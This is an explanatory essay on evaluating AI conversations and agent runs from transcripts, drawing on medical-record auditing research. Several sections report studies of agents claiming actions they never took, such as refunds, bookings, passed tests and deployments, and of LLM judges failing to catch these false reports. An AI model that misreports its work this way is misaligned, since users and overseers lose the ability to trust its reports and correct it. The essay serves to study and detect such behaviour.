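# Judging AI Conversations from Transcripts: When the Record Shows Whether the Decision Was Right

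## What a transcript records, what was decided and what followed

Evaluating an AI conversation means judging how well a system built on a large language model (LLM) served the person who used it. Evaluators usually work from the transcript, which is the stored text of a conversation or task. It includes the messages on both sides, the calls the system made to outside tools such as a booking service, the results those tools returned, and any reasoning the system wrote out along the way. Sometimes a person reads and scores the transcript, but more and more often another language model does. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI evaluation bodies, describes automated grading as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI, because it can handle large volumes and grades every model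 the same way.

Health services research, which studies how medical care reaches patients and how good it is, faced the same problem decades earlier. Researchers scored doctors from their patients' medical records, then had to ask whether the scores reflected the doctors' care or how well it was documented.

Distinguishing the text, the decision and the outcome prevents much confusion. The decision is what the system chose to do (answer, ask, refuse, refer the person elsewhere, act through a tool), given the facts it had or could have obtained. The outcome is what followed in the world, such as a patient's recovery or a refund that reached the customer's card. A wrong decision can appear in a flawless text or, by luck, be followed by a good outcome.

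An agent, meaning a system that works through tools over many steps, also leaves an end state, which is the condition of the files, databases or accounts when it stops. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of booking a flight. The agent may say it has booked the seat, but the test is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic calls that reservation the "outcome". In the medical sense, the reservation is only a step towards an outcome, since the traveller may later find that the flight leaves from the wrong city.

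### Structure, process and outcome

The standard way of dividing up the quality of care comes from Avedis Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), which sorted existing studies by what they assessed. Some assessed structure, such as buildings and equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution organised its work. Others assessed process, which is the care itself, including whether the doctor collected the right information, and enough of it, and whether the findings justified the diagnosis and treatment. A third group assessed outcomes such as recovery, restored function and survival.

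The scheme applies to AI with little adjustment. Structure includes the model, its standing instructions, the tools it can use and whether a human can take over. Process is what happens in the conversation, and outcome has the same meaning as in medicine.

Donabedian wrote that outcomes "remain the ultimate validators of the effectiveness and quality of medical care", but he also explained why they are hard to use. Many things besides care affect whether a patient recovers, and the relevant result may take decades to appear. Satisfaction and social recovery are harder to measure than death. A bad aggregate result also doesn't show where the fault lay. In *The quality of care. How can it be assessed?* (1988), he called for detailed knowledge of the causal links from structure to process to outcome before any assessment begins. In a passage from that paper quoted on the Healthcare Economist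 website, he explained that outcomes reflect every contribution to care, including the patient's own, so nobody can tell what went wrong without going back to the process.

Donabedian thought estimates of quality based on process were less stable and less final than those based on outcomes, though perhaps closer to the question of whether a doctor practises medicine properly. Brook, McGlynn and Cleary (1996), in *Quality of Health Care*, argued that a process criterion is credible only if meeting it changes outcomes, and an outcome criterion only if something within the professionals' control would change the outcome. They preferred process as usually the more sensitive measure, because an error in care does not always lead to a poor outcome.

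Brook and his co-authors cite a study in which the two methods gave very different results. Reviewers who checked care against explicit criteria, fixed in advance, found that 2 per cent of patients had received adequate care. When reviewers instead judged, without set criteria, whether better care could have improved the result, the figure was 63 per cent. Brook and his co-authors defend the 2 per cent, provided that the criteria rest on rigorous data and expert judgement. Their defence depends mostly on that condition, because a strict list that omits what mattered doesn't measure whether the care was adequate.

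### Scoring the text and scoring the result

A documentation-based measure of quality uses the record of what someone did, while an outcome-based measure uses what happened afterwards. The documentation-based measure is an indirect measure of process because it relies on notes, whereas an observer in the consulting room can assess process without them.

For AI conversations the usual documentation-based instrument is the rubric, a list of criteria against which a grader scores a transcript. The idea comes from educational measurement, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains, and its purpose is to turn an implicit sense of quality into explicit statements that a grader can check one at a time. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the arithmetic. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$, a verifier $v$ returns 1 if the reply meets criterion $c_k$ and 0 if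 it does not. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, none of them negative, and the weights add up to 1:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, v(x,y,c_k)$$

The score is thus the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets.

The verifier is commonly an LLM judge, a language model asked to score another model's transcript. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants, a panel of judge models receives the rubric, the user's messages, the assistant's replies, and its tool calls and their results. *MedPI* (2026) uses LLM judges to score conversations between patients and AI doctors on 105 separate dimensions. Much of the appeal of LLM judges is that they can handle a volume of grading that few people would keep up for long. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used LLM reviewers to look for cheating in its evaluations because it had too many transcripts for staff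 to read. Anthropic advises developers to calibrate such judges closely against human experts and to let them answer "Unknown" when they have insufficient information.

An end-state check examines the outcome instead of the text. In Anthropic's example of a refund request, a program checks whether the support ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed", whatever the agent wrote to the customer. This is stronger evidence than any message, but it is available only for tasks that change something that can be inspected, such as a database, and giving advice does not.

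### Where a transcript resembles a medical record

Donabedian called clinical records the source documents for most studies of process, but gave reasons to distrust them. Office records were often too sketchy to use, and statements in them could be false. The main problem was that records were incomplete, and he described a long-running dispute over whether an assessor who works from them "is rating the record or the care provided". The dispute is hard to settle because keeping good records is part of good practice. A poor record therefore counts against the doctor, but it also hides what else the doctor did. Judging the care separately from the record requires a second source, such as direct observation.

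Interviews with the doctor are another possible source, but a less satisfactory one. In one study that Donabedian cites, interviews with the attending physicians changed the classification of whether the admission was necessary or the stay was the right length in 12.6 per cent of cases. An investigator with long experience of the method objected that the surveyor ends up either taking the doctor's word that the care was optimal or concluding that the doctor's statements were untrue.

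Some parts of a transcript avoid some of these problems. Brook and his co-authors describe a woman who has just learned that she has breast cancer. Given the shock, she may not remember whether her doctor discussed the options for removing it, and the doctor may not have written it down. An audiotape would have caught the whole conversation, so it would settle what the doctor told her. They consider a survey better for learning what the patient understood, and the medical record better for learning whether the next doctor could tell what had happened.

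When the assistant's reply is itself the service, as when someone asks what a clause in a lease means, the transcript contains exactly what the person received. An ordinary medical record is much less complete. When Romm and colleagues compared doctors' records with verbatim transcripts of the same visits, the records contained 59 per cent of the units of information found in either source.

An agent's closing report is closer to the doctor's note, because the agent writes it after the work for a reader who was not watching. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how far such reports can be trusted. They gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, with few enough files to fit in each model's context. They then checked the log of tool calls to see whether at least one line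 unique to each file had reached the agent, a lenient standard for having read it. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8 per cent ended in a report that claimed a complete review, and another 27.5 per cent ended in a report that did not mention the gap.

Smyth and colleagues could catch this because an agent's transcript holds both the log and the agent's report about it. A grader who has only the final message can't check the report against the log. Written-out reasoning calls for similar caution, since it is also the model's own account. Earlier studies that Smyth and colleagues cite found cases where a model's explanation left out what had driven its answer.

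Tool results come from outside the agent and can be wrong, just as a laboratory report can mislead a doctor. Donabedian retells the case of a hospital whose pathologist had reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb lining, in 60 to 65 per cent of the scrapings he examined. The true figure was between 5 and 8 per cent. A surgeon who acted on those reports treated many women for a condition they did not have. But Donabedian observed that if we are judging the logic of the doctor's actions, the doctor may have performed well on bad data. The same is true of an assistant that relied on a faulty database, at least if it had no reasonable way to notice the fault.

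A transcript shares two limitations with a medical record. It leaves out facts that nobody asked for or volunteered, and it ends with the last message, so it doesn't show whether the person followed the advice, misread it, or asked someone else and did the opposite. A person who writes "Thanks, that helps" might go on to do any of these.

### Four ways the record and the decision separate

**The agent claims an action it did not take.** In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has changed the reservation and refunded $686, when the database shows neither. He calls this false success, and classed 616 of 1,730 failed runs on a customer-service benchmark (36 per cent) this way. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the fault as a mismatch between two yes-or-no judgements, whether the logged actions support completion of the task and whether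 the final report claims completion.

Judge models can mistake false successes for real ones even when they read the whole exchange. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, one of which included the full task specification, and none scored above 0.65 AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones. The judges took confident closing language as evidence of completion. They were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, well behind the best available now, so newer models may score higher, though they presumably still tend to believe a well-phrased ending.

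**A needed question is never asked.** Suppose someone wants to know which painkiller to take for a sore knee. The assistant recommends ibuprofen and gives the correct dose, but it never asks about other medicines and so doesn't learn that the person is on a blood thinner. The transcript doesn't show that a question is missing, and a grader who knows only what the assistant knew will find the answer consistent with everything on the page. Nobody has a list of the facts the assistant should have found out about a real member of the public, but test designers can create one by inventing the patient. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), the patient is simulated, and the evaluator model receives that patient's reference facts along with the conversation, so it can list what the AI doctor failed to find out.

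**Every required step is present but the plan is wrong for this person.** The record shows surface compliance, since it has everything a checklist demands, but the plan lacks suitability, which the medical literature calls appropriateness: being right for this person in this situation. *Contextual errors and failures individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010) studies one form of this fault, the contextual error, in which a doctor overlooks something about the patient's life, such as money, behaviour or access to care. In *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, an interview published by his university, UIC, Weiner gives the example of a patient whose diabetes is out of control because they have lost their insurance and cannot pay for the medicine. The doctor raises the dose, a plan that "looks good on paper", as Weiner puts it, because it is the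 right protocol for poorly controlled diabetes.

**A good decision can leave a thin record.** Donabedian quotes Clute, an observer of Canadian general practice, who held that inadequate records were "not incompatible with practice of a good, or even an excellent quality". Family doctors often knew a patient from years of earlier visits and wrote little down. An AI assistant's transcript can be incomplete in the same way if it omits the memory of past sessions that the assistant drew on. Brevity alone can also make a good decision look poor. A two-line reply that tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance is right, though it may fail half the items on a communication rubric.

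Thin records make a score too low, while the other faults make it too high, so an evaluator cannot correct a documentation-based measure by subtracting a fixed amount. Rosenfeld, another of the investigators Donabedian reviewed, took a more careful approach. For each case that lost marks, he noted whether poor recording could have been the reason ("presumptive" evidence) or could not have been ("substantial" evidence). Hospitals that did badly on one tended to do badly on the other, which suggests that in his sample the records were a fair, if indirect, sign of the quality of care. It is doubtful that the same is true of AI systems, because a language model can easily produce text that looks thorough, which makes that appearance weaker evidence of careful work.

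### A constructed example: worsening asthma

The following conversation is invented. It adapts a case from *Uncharted territory*, a study by Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues in which actors visited doctors while posing as real patients.

A person with asthma tells an AI assistant that their symptoms have been getting worse for two months and that they wake up coughing at night. They have a prescription for a brand-name steroid inhaler, to be used daily, and ask whether they need something stronger. The assistant says these symptoms mean the asthma is poorly controlled, and that the usual next step is a higher dose of the steroid or a second maintenance medicine. It tells the person to see their prescriber within the week, reminds them to use the inhaler every day and with the right technique, and lists the signs that call for emergency care. The person thanks it and leaves.

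The person lost their job in the spring and cannot afford their inhaler, so they use it only on bad days. They needed a cheaper generic inhaler. They asked about strength and did not mention any of this, and the assistant did not ask.

A plausible rubric for the conversation, also invented, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the asthma is poorly controlled | 0.20 | Yes |
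| Describes the standard step up in treatment | 0.30 | Yes |
| Mentions daily use and inhaler technique | 0.15 | Yes |
| Directs the person to their prescriber | 0.15 | Yes |
| Lists the signs of an emergency | 0.20 | Yes |

The reply scores 1.00, and a judge that awarded every point would be right on each one. The third row comes closest to the problem, but a reminder to use the inhaler every day satisfies it. Only a question ("are you managing to take it every day?") would have revealed why the person wasn't using it daily.

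Adding a row about cost would help only a little. If it had a weight of 0.10 and the other weights shrank to make room, the same reply would still score 0.90. Donabedian saw this problem in the scoring systems of his day. He noted that care can be good in most of its parts but "disastrously inadequate in the aggregate" because of one vital error, which a sum of points does not reflect.

By the definition above, the decision was wrong and not just unlucky, because the assistant could have obtained the missing fact with one short question. The fault would be easier to prove if the person had mentioned the lost job in their first message, since the transcript would then contain a clue that the assistant ignored. It contains no such clue, and there is no end state to inspect. The transcript would be the same whether the prescriber raises the dose, leaving the person facing a more expensive inhaler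 that they will not buy, or a pharmacist asks about money and solves the problem that afternoon.

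## Check whether the record is true

Every line of the asthma transcript was accurate, but the decision was still wrong. Many other records describe actions that nobody took or omit actions that somebody did take, and these errors carry over into any score based on the record. Health researchers measured such errors by watching the visit and then reading the note.

### Doctors' notes compared with observation

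In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) followed nine emergency medicine residents (licensed doctors still training in a specialty) through 180 visits at two teaching hospitals. Observers in the room ticked each part of the physical examination on a form as the doctor performed it, and recorded the conversation. The residents believed they were in a time-and-motion study, so they had no special reason to write their notes more carefully than usual. The researchers compared these observations and recordings with two parts of the electronic note, the review of systems (the symptoms the doctor asked about, sorted into 14 body systems) and the physical examination.

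Observation confirmed 38.5 per cent of the body systems that the doctors recorded asking about. For examinations, counting only entries an observer could check, the figure was 53.2 per cent. The median note listed all 14 systems of symptoms, while the median recording supported five. Agreement was this low even though Berdahl and colleagues favoured the doctors when a symptom could belong to several systems, classifying it to raise the count of systems discussed and lower the count documented.

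A stock phrase accounts for a good part of the gap in symptoms. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, meaning that the patient had no other symptoms. The researchers took this as a claim to have asked about all 14 systems. When they ignored the phrase, the confirmed share rose by nearly 16 percentage points, to 54.2 per cent. Anyone who checks a record has to decide how literally to take such phrases.

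Berdahl and colleagues also sorted the documented examinations by body region and by the patient's reason for coming, to see where the unsupported entries fell. The table shows how many examinations were documented and how many of those the observers could not confirm.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
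| Ear, nose or throat complaint | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary complaint | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, 3 of 55 examinations of that region lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 ear, nose and throat examinations. Across the whole table, 7 of 101 examinations of the region matching the complaint lacked support, compared with 75 of 155 examinations of other regions.

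So the residents mostly did examine the part of the body the patient had come about. The table gives no support for reading the 53.2 per cent figure to mean that half of these patients went without an examination they needed. The unsupported entries were mostly for examinations that probably mattered less, in notes shaped by automatic text and by payment rules that rewarded length. The note is still poor evidence, because a later doctor who reads that the throat looked normal can't tell that nobody looked. A checklist with a point for every system would also give most of its unearned points for examinations of little relevance.

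The relevance analysis is small, and nobody had validated the method before. It also shows only that an examination took place, not whether the doctor examined the region well. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates who may have missed manoeuvres that a doctor would notice, so some unconfirmed entries were probably true.

### Errors in both directions

Records also leave out good care, and in some settings that is the larger error. In *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?*, Luck, Peabody and colleagues (2000) sent actors to 20 doctors at two clinics for military veterans. Each actor played a patient with diabetes, chronic lung disease, coronary artery disease or low back pain, then filled in a checklist of what the doctor did. Reviewers scored the charts from the same 160 visits against the same criteria. The doctors averaged 68 per cent on the actors' checklists and 54 per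 cent on their charts.

The charts recorded 70 per cent of the necessary actions that the doctors had performed (sensitivity). They correctly left out 81 per cent of the necessary actions that the doctors had not performed (specificity) and wrongly included the other 19 per cent.

Suppose the visits required 100 actions. The doctors performed 68 of them, and the charts recorded 70 per cent of those, or about 48. The charts also recorded as done 19 per cent of the 32 actions the doctors skipped, or about 6. That makes 54, the average chart score. (The match is approximate because the published scores give some items more weight.) An evaluator who compares only the two averages would see that the chart score was 14 points too low, but not that the charts missed about 20 actions that took place and added about 6 that did not.

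Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, found the same mixture with a stronger check. They used unannounced standardised patients, actors who see a clinician about a scripted condition without revealing that they are actors. The actors secretly recorded their visits. The researchers compared 105 notes by 36 doctors with the recordings and found 636 errors. In 181 of them the doctor had charted a finding that was never made, and in the other 455 the doctor had left out one that was. Ninety per cent of the notes contained at least one error.

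Notes omit some kinds of facts more often than others. For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), a team led by a different Weiner, recorded 49 visits by real patients on video. Notes included a psychosocial matter 92 per cent of the time when the clinician brought it up, but 45 per cent of the time when the patient did. Contextual errors involve such facts about a patient's life, so a reviewer who looks for those errors in the notes will often lack the facts needed to find them. The study's reviewers gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, although nearly half of the notes contained something that the transcript did not support, so a general accuracy rating is evidently a weak test of whether particular statements are true.

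Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, reviewed 15 reports from 11 studies that compared direct observation with records, patients' accounts or clinicians' own accounts. The accuracy of records depended heavily on the action. In the largest study, which covered more than 4,400 visits, the share of observed actions that the records captured ranged from 8 per cent for advice about diet to 92 per cent for laboratory tests. In another study, the records captured 83 per cent of blood pressure measurements, 31 per cent of conversations about smoking and 29 per cent of those about alcohol. A laboratory test produces an order and a result even if the doctor's note is poor, whereas advice is recorded only if somebody writes it down.

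For some actions, another source was more complete than the records. In the study of smoking and alcohol, patients' questionnaires picked up 74 per cent of the conversations about smoking, more than twice the records' share. But only about half of the smoking conversations that patients reported had actually happened.

Hrisos and colleagues also found faults in the sources that researchers had treated as the truth. An audio recording missed blood pressure measurements that the doctor took without speaking. In a study of three paediatricians, the records' specificity for the diagnosis was 9 per cent when checked against the tape, because the doctors had written down diagnoses they did not say aloud. The tape was a good check on what the family heard, but not on whether the doctor had made a diagnosis. A video study captured a median of 48 per cent of the content its researchers were interested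 in, ranging from 10 to 100 per cent depending on the action.

Hrisos and colleagues judged that only four of the 15 reports used suitable statistical methods. Several relied on correlation, which cannot reveal a constant bias. If every doctor's record scored 20 points above the care the doctor gave, the correlation would be perfect. In AI evaluation, correlation would likewise miss the bias of an LLM judge whose scores rise and fall with those of human experts but are always too high. Hrisos and colleagues preferred sensitivity and specificity, calculated separately for each kind of action.

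### Agents that report work they did not do

When an agent works on a database, the record can be checked against the database instead of an observer's account. Advani used this method to study false success on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required. He collected 9,876 runs from eight model families, and 1,730 of the runs failed. On AppWorld, coding agents operate simulated personal apps, such as email, payments and shopping, and automatic tests check what changed.

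To find the false successes on tau2-bench, Advani compared the agent's last message in each failed run with two lists of phrases. The first list held claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and mentions of a refund with a dollar amount. The second held admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed". He counted a run as a false success if the message matched only the first list, and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. This gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. He classed the remaining 361 runs, which matched both lists or neither, as ambiguous.

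In AppWorld, the agents wrote "success" or "fail" into a database field when they stopped, so Advani didn't need a phrase list. Advani left out two agent designs that never wrote "fail", since their "success" carried no information. Agents of the other designs wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status (75.8 per cent). The agents used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

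On tau2-bench, false success made up 45 to 48 per cent of failures in the airline and retail tasks but 3 per cent in telecom. Advani suggests that false success may be rarer in telecom because the simulated customer can check the state of things independently. He offers this as a hypothesis, since only one domain works this way and it supplied just 15 cases. Missed phrases can't explain most of the gap. Although the phrase list's specific phrases mostly concern bookings, orders and refunds, 79 per cent of the telecom failures matched the list of admissions and handovers.

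These figures are shares of failed runs, but a customer who has just read "your refund has been processed" doesn't know whether the run failed. The share of completion claims that are false is more useful to that customer. If every successful run also ended with such a claim, that share is about 11 per cent for the airline, 12 per cent for the shop and under half of one per cent for telecom, based on Advani's counts.

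### How well judges detect false success

Advani turned each judge model's answer, on whether the agent had completed the task, into a suspicion score. AUROC, the measure on which none of the judges passed 0.65, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and it has a simple meaning. Take one false success and one real success at random, and let $s_F$ and $s_T$ be the suspicion scores that the judge gives them. Then

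$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_F > s_T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_F = s_T)$$

It is the probability that the judge finds the false success in a pair more suspicious, with ties counting as half. At 0.65, the judge orders about 35 of every 100 pairs wrongly.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, 0.640, when Advani deleted the agent's closing message from the transcript. With the message left in, it scored 0.576. Giving it the full task specification did not improve the score further (0.632). The judges also favored confident endings among the failed runs, rating false successes as more complete than honest failures.

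His AppWorld result is much weaker evidence against judges. The best judge scored 0.54 there, but the test compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed the task, would answer "no" every time and score 0.5.

Simple text classifiers did better. They are trained on labeled examples and use only the words and word pairs in a transcript. On tau2-bench tasks that were not in their training data, they reached an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.85. Advani recommends using them to choose which runs a person should look at. This seems reasonable, but the size of their advantage is uncertain for two reasons.

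The mix of domains raises the classifiers' scores. Telecom runs supplied 44 per cent of the real successes and only 2 per cent of the false ones, so a rule that labelled every telecom run real and every other run false would score about 0.71 on the whole collection. When Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, the score fell to about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

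He also reports that when each method flags the 10 per cent of runs it rates most suspicious, a classifier catches 72 per cent of false successes and the best judge catches 13 per cent. His figures imply that false successes made up about 7 per cent of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45 per cent in the judge's. At 45 per cent, even a perfect judge that flagged 10 per cent of runs could catch only about 22 per cent of the false successes.

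The labels are also imperfect. A person who checked 200 of them by hand agreed with 91.5 per cent, but the phrase rule doesn't check whether the agent did what it claimed. If an agent cancels the wrong booking and truthfully says it has cancelled a booking, it has failed the task and its message matches the completion list, so the rule labels the run a false success. Another worry is that the tau2-bench classifiers learned from the closing messages that had produced the labels. Advani trained one on everything except the closing message, and it did almost as well (0.924, against 0.934 on a random split of the runs).

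Newer models still overstate their work. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test of robot control with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, agents often declared success despite failures they could have observed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own logs. Of these reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the log supported.

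Judges, however, have become much better at finding such claims, provided that they get the right task. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that picks out each claim in a report, compares it with the log and gives its evidence. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. The same model with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, and access to the same log, found 60 per cent, with 79 per cent of its alarms correct. The method therefore mattered even with the model held constant. (The answer key came from people who read the same logs, so these figures show agreement with a careful reader. Neither the reader nor the checker could see beyond the log.)

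Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows why a judge's input matters as much as its skill. He planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four kinds of fault, a mid-sized judge model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the faulty runs. These faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge read the same text as in the clean runs and flagged those just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

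A model can still be too lenient when it checks single claims. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, decide whether agents' logs supported the agents' claims. On a sample of 99, the model accepted 67 per cent and a person who read the same logs accepted 36 per cent, so the researchers discarded the measure. Anyone who uses a model for this work should first compare its judgements with a person's on the same logs.

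### A procedure for checking claims

The check begins with a list of every claim of action in the transcript. One sentence may contain several. "I've cancelled the order, refunded $40 and emailed you the label" makes three claims, any of which could be false on its own. The list includes claims of having looked at something, such as "I checked the returns policy", and vague claims such as "you're all set". It also includes claims in what an agent produces, such as emails and calendar entries. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in a welcome email that the staff handbook was attached, but did not attach it. Another agent put flights in the user's calendar as "confirmed" although it had never verified the booking. Many transcripts in which the AI only gives advice, like the asthma conversation, contain no claims of action, so this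 check doesn't apply to them.

Next, for each claim, the evaluator names a source that could show the claim to be false and that the agent did not write. A ticket that the agent marked "resolved" doesn't qualify. The examples in this table are invented, except for the last row, which follows a case in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich where an agent reported passing tests although it had only searched through the test files.

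| Claim | Independent source | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| "I've cancelled your order" | The order's status in the shop's database | A cancellation request with no result |
| "I've refunded $40 to your card" | The payment company's record, with amount and card | The agent's note on the ticket |
| "I've emailed you the return label" | The sent message and its attachment | An email that mentions a label |
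| "I checked the returns policy" | A logged call that returned the policy's text | A correct statement of the policy |
| "All tests pass" | The test program's output for the final version | A search through the test files |

The source must also be about the right object. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". The work was real, but the changes had gone to a different branch (a separate line of the code) from the one the user was waiting for. In another case, the agent reported its fix "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one. It helps to write down the exact order number, file or version before looking. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) builds this into software that rejects a proposed finding unless it points to a suitable place in the log or the final state. If a finding says an action is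 missing, the software searches the log or state to check.

When something can undo the work, the timing of a check matters. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to repair a database while an outside process they could not reach restored the fault about once a second. Eleven of the 17 agents reported the fault resolved after running a test that succeeded just before the fault returned, so their reports were false but based on real test results. A second check some time later would have revealed the error. The right delay depends on the action. A refund, for example, may take several days to reach the card.

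Some claims will have no independent source, and the evaluator should count these separately rather than assume they are true. Berdahl and colleagues counted 272 of the 1,701 body systems that the notes recorded as examined this way, because the wording (such as "respirations unlabored") described no action by the doctor that an observer could have seen. The evaluator also should not treat missing evidence as failure. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists cases where a phone agent had completed its task but the judge marked it as failed because the change, such as a deleted database entry, did not appear on the screen.

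Few evaluators can check every claim, so most will check a sample. A random sample gives an estimate of how often claims are false. The sample should be larger than intuition suggests. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. With no false alarms in 30 runs, the limit would be about 12 per cent.

In addition to the random sample, the evaluator should check every claim that someone will rely on for money, health or safety. The emergency notes were least reliable where the least depended on them, but nobody has shown that agents' reports follow the same pattern. Claims of completion deserve more attention than admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents that build other agents. In the building and improvement tasks, agents claimed completion in all nine of the unsupported reports. They admitted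 partial completion or failure in 21 other reports, and the record contradicted none of those.

The checks so far find claims in the report that no action in the log supports. To find actions the report leaves out, the evaluator goes through the log and looks for each action in the report. Most omissions are harmless, and a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports referred to about one action in eleven. They also found that only 0.3 per cent of nearly 356,000 actions were commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. That is few enough to check every one, which matters because a user who isn't told about a deleted folder may not notice until the backups are gone too.

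## Test with cases whose hidden facts are known

A record can pass all of these checks even when the decision was bad. If the doctor never asks the right question, an accurate note will show sensible treatment for the wrong problem. An evaluator can find this kind of error only by learning the missing fact from another source, and the surest way to know that fact is to use an invented patient whose details are set in advance.

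*Uncharted territory* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) used unannounced standardised patients, whose cases were invented, to estimate how much error medical records conceal. The researchers knew which services each patient needed, so they could price every service that a doctor missed or ordered unnecessarily. They used the rates of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Over 399 visits, the errors came to about $174,000. A reviewer who had only the records and did not know the correct diagnoses could have found $8,745 of that, or 5 per cent.

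The total includes services that patients needed and did not get, so it measures the size of the errors more than money wasted. Schwartz and Weiner own a company that offers consulting based on such actor visits, which gives them an interest in showing that records are inadequate. But their explanation doesn't depend on the exact sum. The recorded treatment was typically appropriate for the diagnosis the doctor wrote down, even when that diagnosis was wrong. The facts about the patient's life that would have exposed the error were often missing from the record.

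### Actors with planted facts

The visits came from the 2010 study of contextual errors by Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver. Actors visited 111 internists (doctors who specialise in adult medicine) at 14 practices and presented four cases. In each visit the actor dropped two hints, one of a possible medical complication and one of a possible complication in the patient's life. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, call the second kind a "contextual red flag". Examples include missed appointments and a treatable disease that is no longer under control.

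Both hints appeared in every version of a case, and only the actor's answers to follow-up questions differed. In the asthma case, a doctor who asked might learn that the patient had reflux disease (stomach acid rising into the gullet), could not afford the prescribed inhaler, had both problems or had neither. The doctor therefore had to ask to find out whether a hint was a false alarm.

| Complication behind the hints | Visits with error-free care |
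|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Medical only | 38% |
| Patient's life only | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Doctors followed up 63 per cent of the medical hints and 51 per cent of the hints about the patient's life. If every doctor who followed up the second kind had acted on the answer, and had made other errors only as often as in the uncomplicated visits, about 37 per cent of plans (0.51 × 0.73) would have been free of error when the complication lay in the patient's life. The actual figure was 22 per cent, so it seems that many doctors heard about the problem but didn't address it in their plans. A later feedback programme for US veterans' clinics, described in *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, separately measures the share of red flags that clinicians ask about and the share of relevant circumstances that their plans address.

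The researchers in this study took each treatment plan from the visit note, according to *Contextual Errors Lead to Avoidable Cost* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2009), an interim report. A doctor who told the patient about a cheaper inhaler but didn't write it down would have counted as making an error. This weakness also affects the 73 per cent, so it probably explains only part of the drop.

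The 2010 paper also warns that these are not error rates for ordinary practice, because every visit gave the doctor an opportunity to make the error. Recordings of real visits give a closer estimate. For the 2013 study, Weiner and colleagues had veterans carry hidden recorders to appointments with 139 trainee doctors, and found 548 red flags. The doctors asked about 177 of them (32 per cent). A relevant circumstance came to light behind 208 flags, sometimes because the patient volunteered it, and the doctor's plan ignored it in 85 of those cases (41 per cent). Unlike in a study with actors, the researchers could not tell whether anything lay behind a flag if the doctor didn't ask about it and the patient didn't explain it.

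### Charts and written cases compared with actors

Actors can also show how well cheaper measures work. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), John Peabody's team scored doctors in three ways against the same guideline-based criteria. The doctors averaged 76.2 per cent on the reports of unannounced actors, 71.0 per cent on vignettes (written cases that matched the actors' scripts) and 65.6 per cent on the charts from the actors' visits. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) describes a follow-up with 116 doctors, who averaged 73 per cent with actors, 68 per cent on vignettes and 63 per cent from records.

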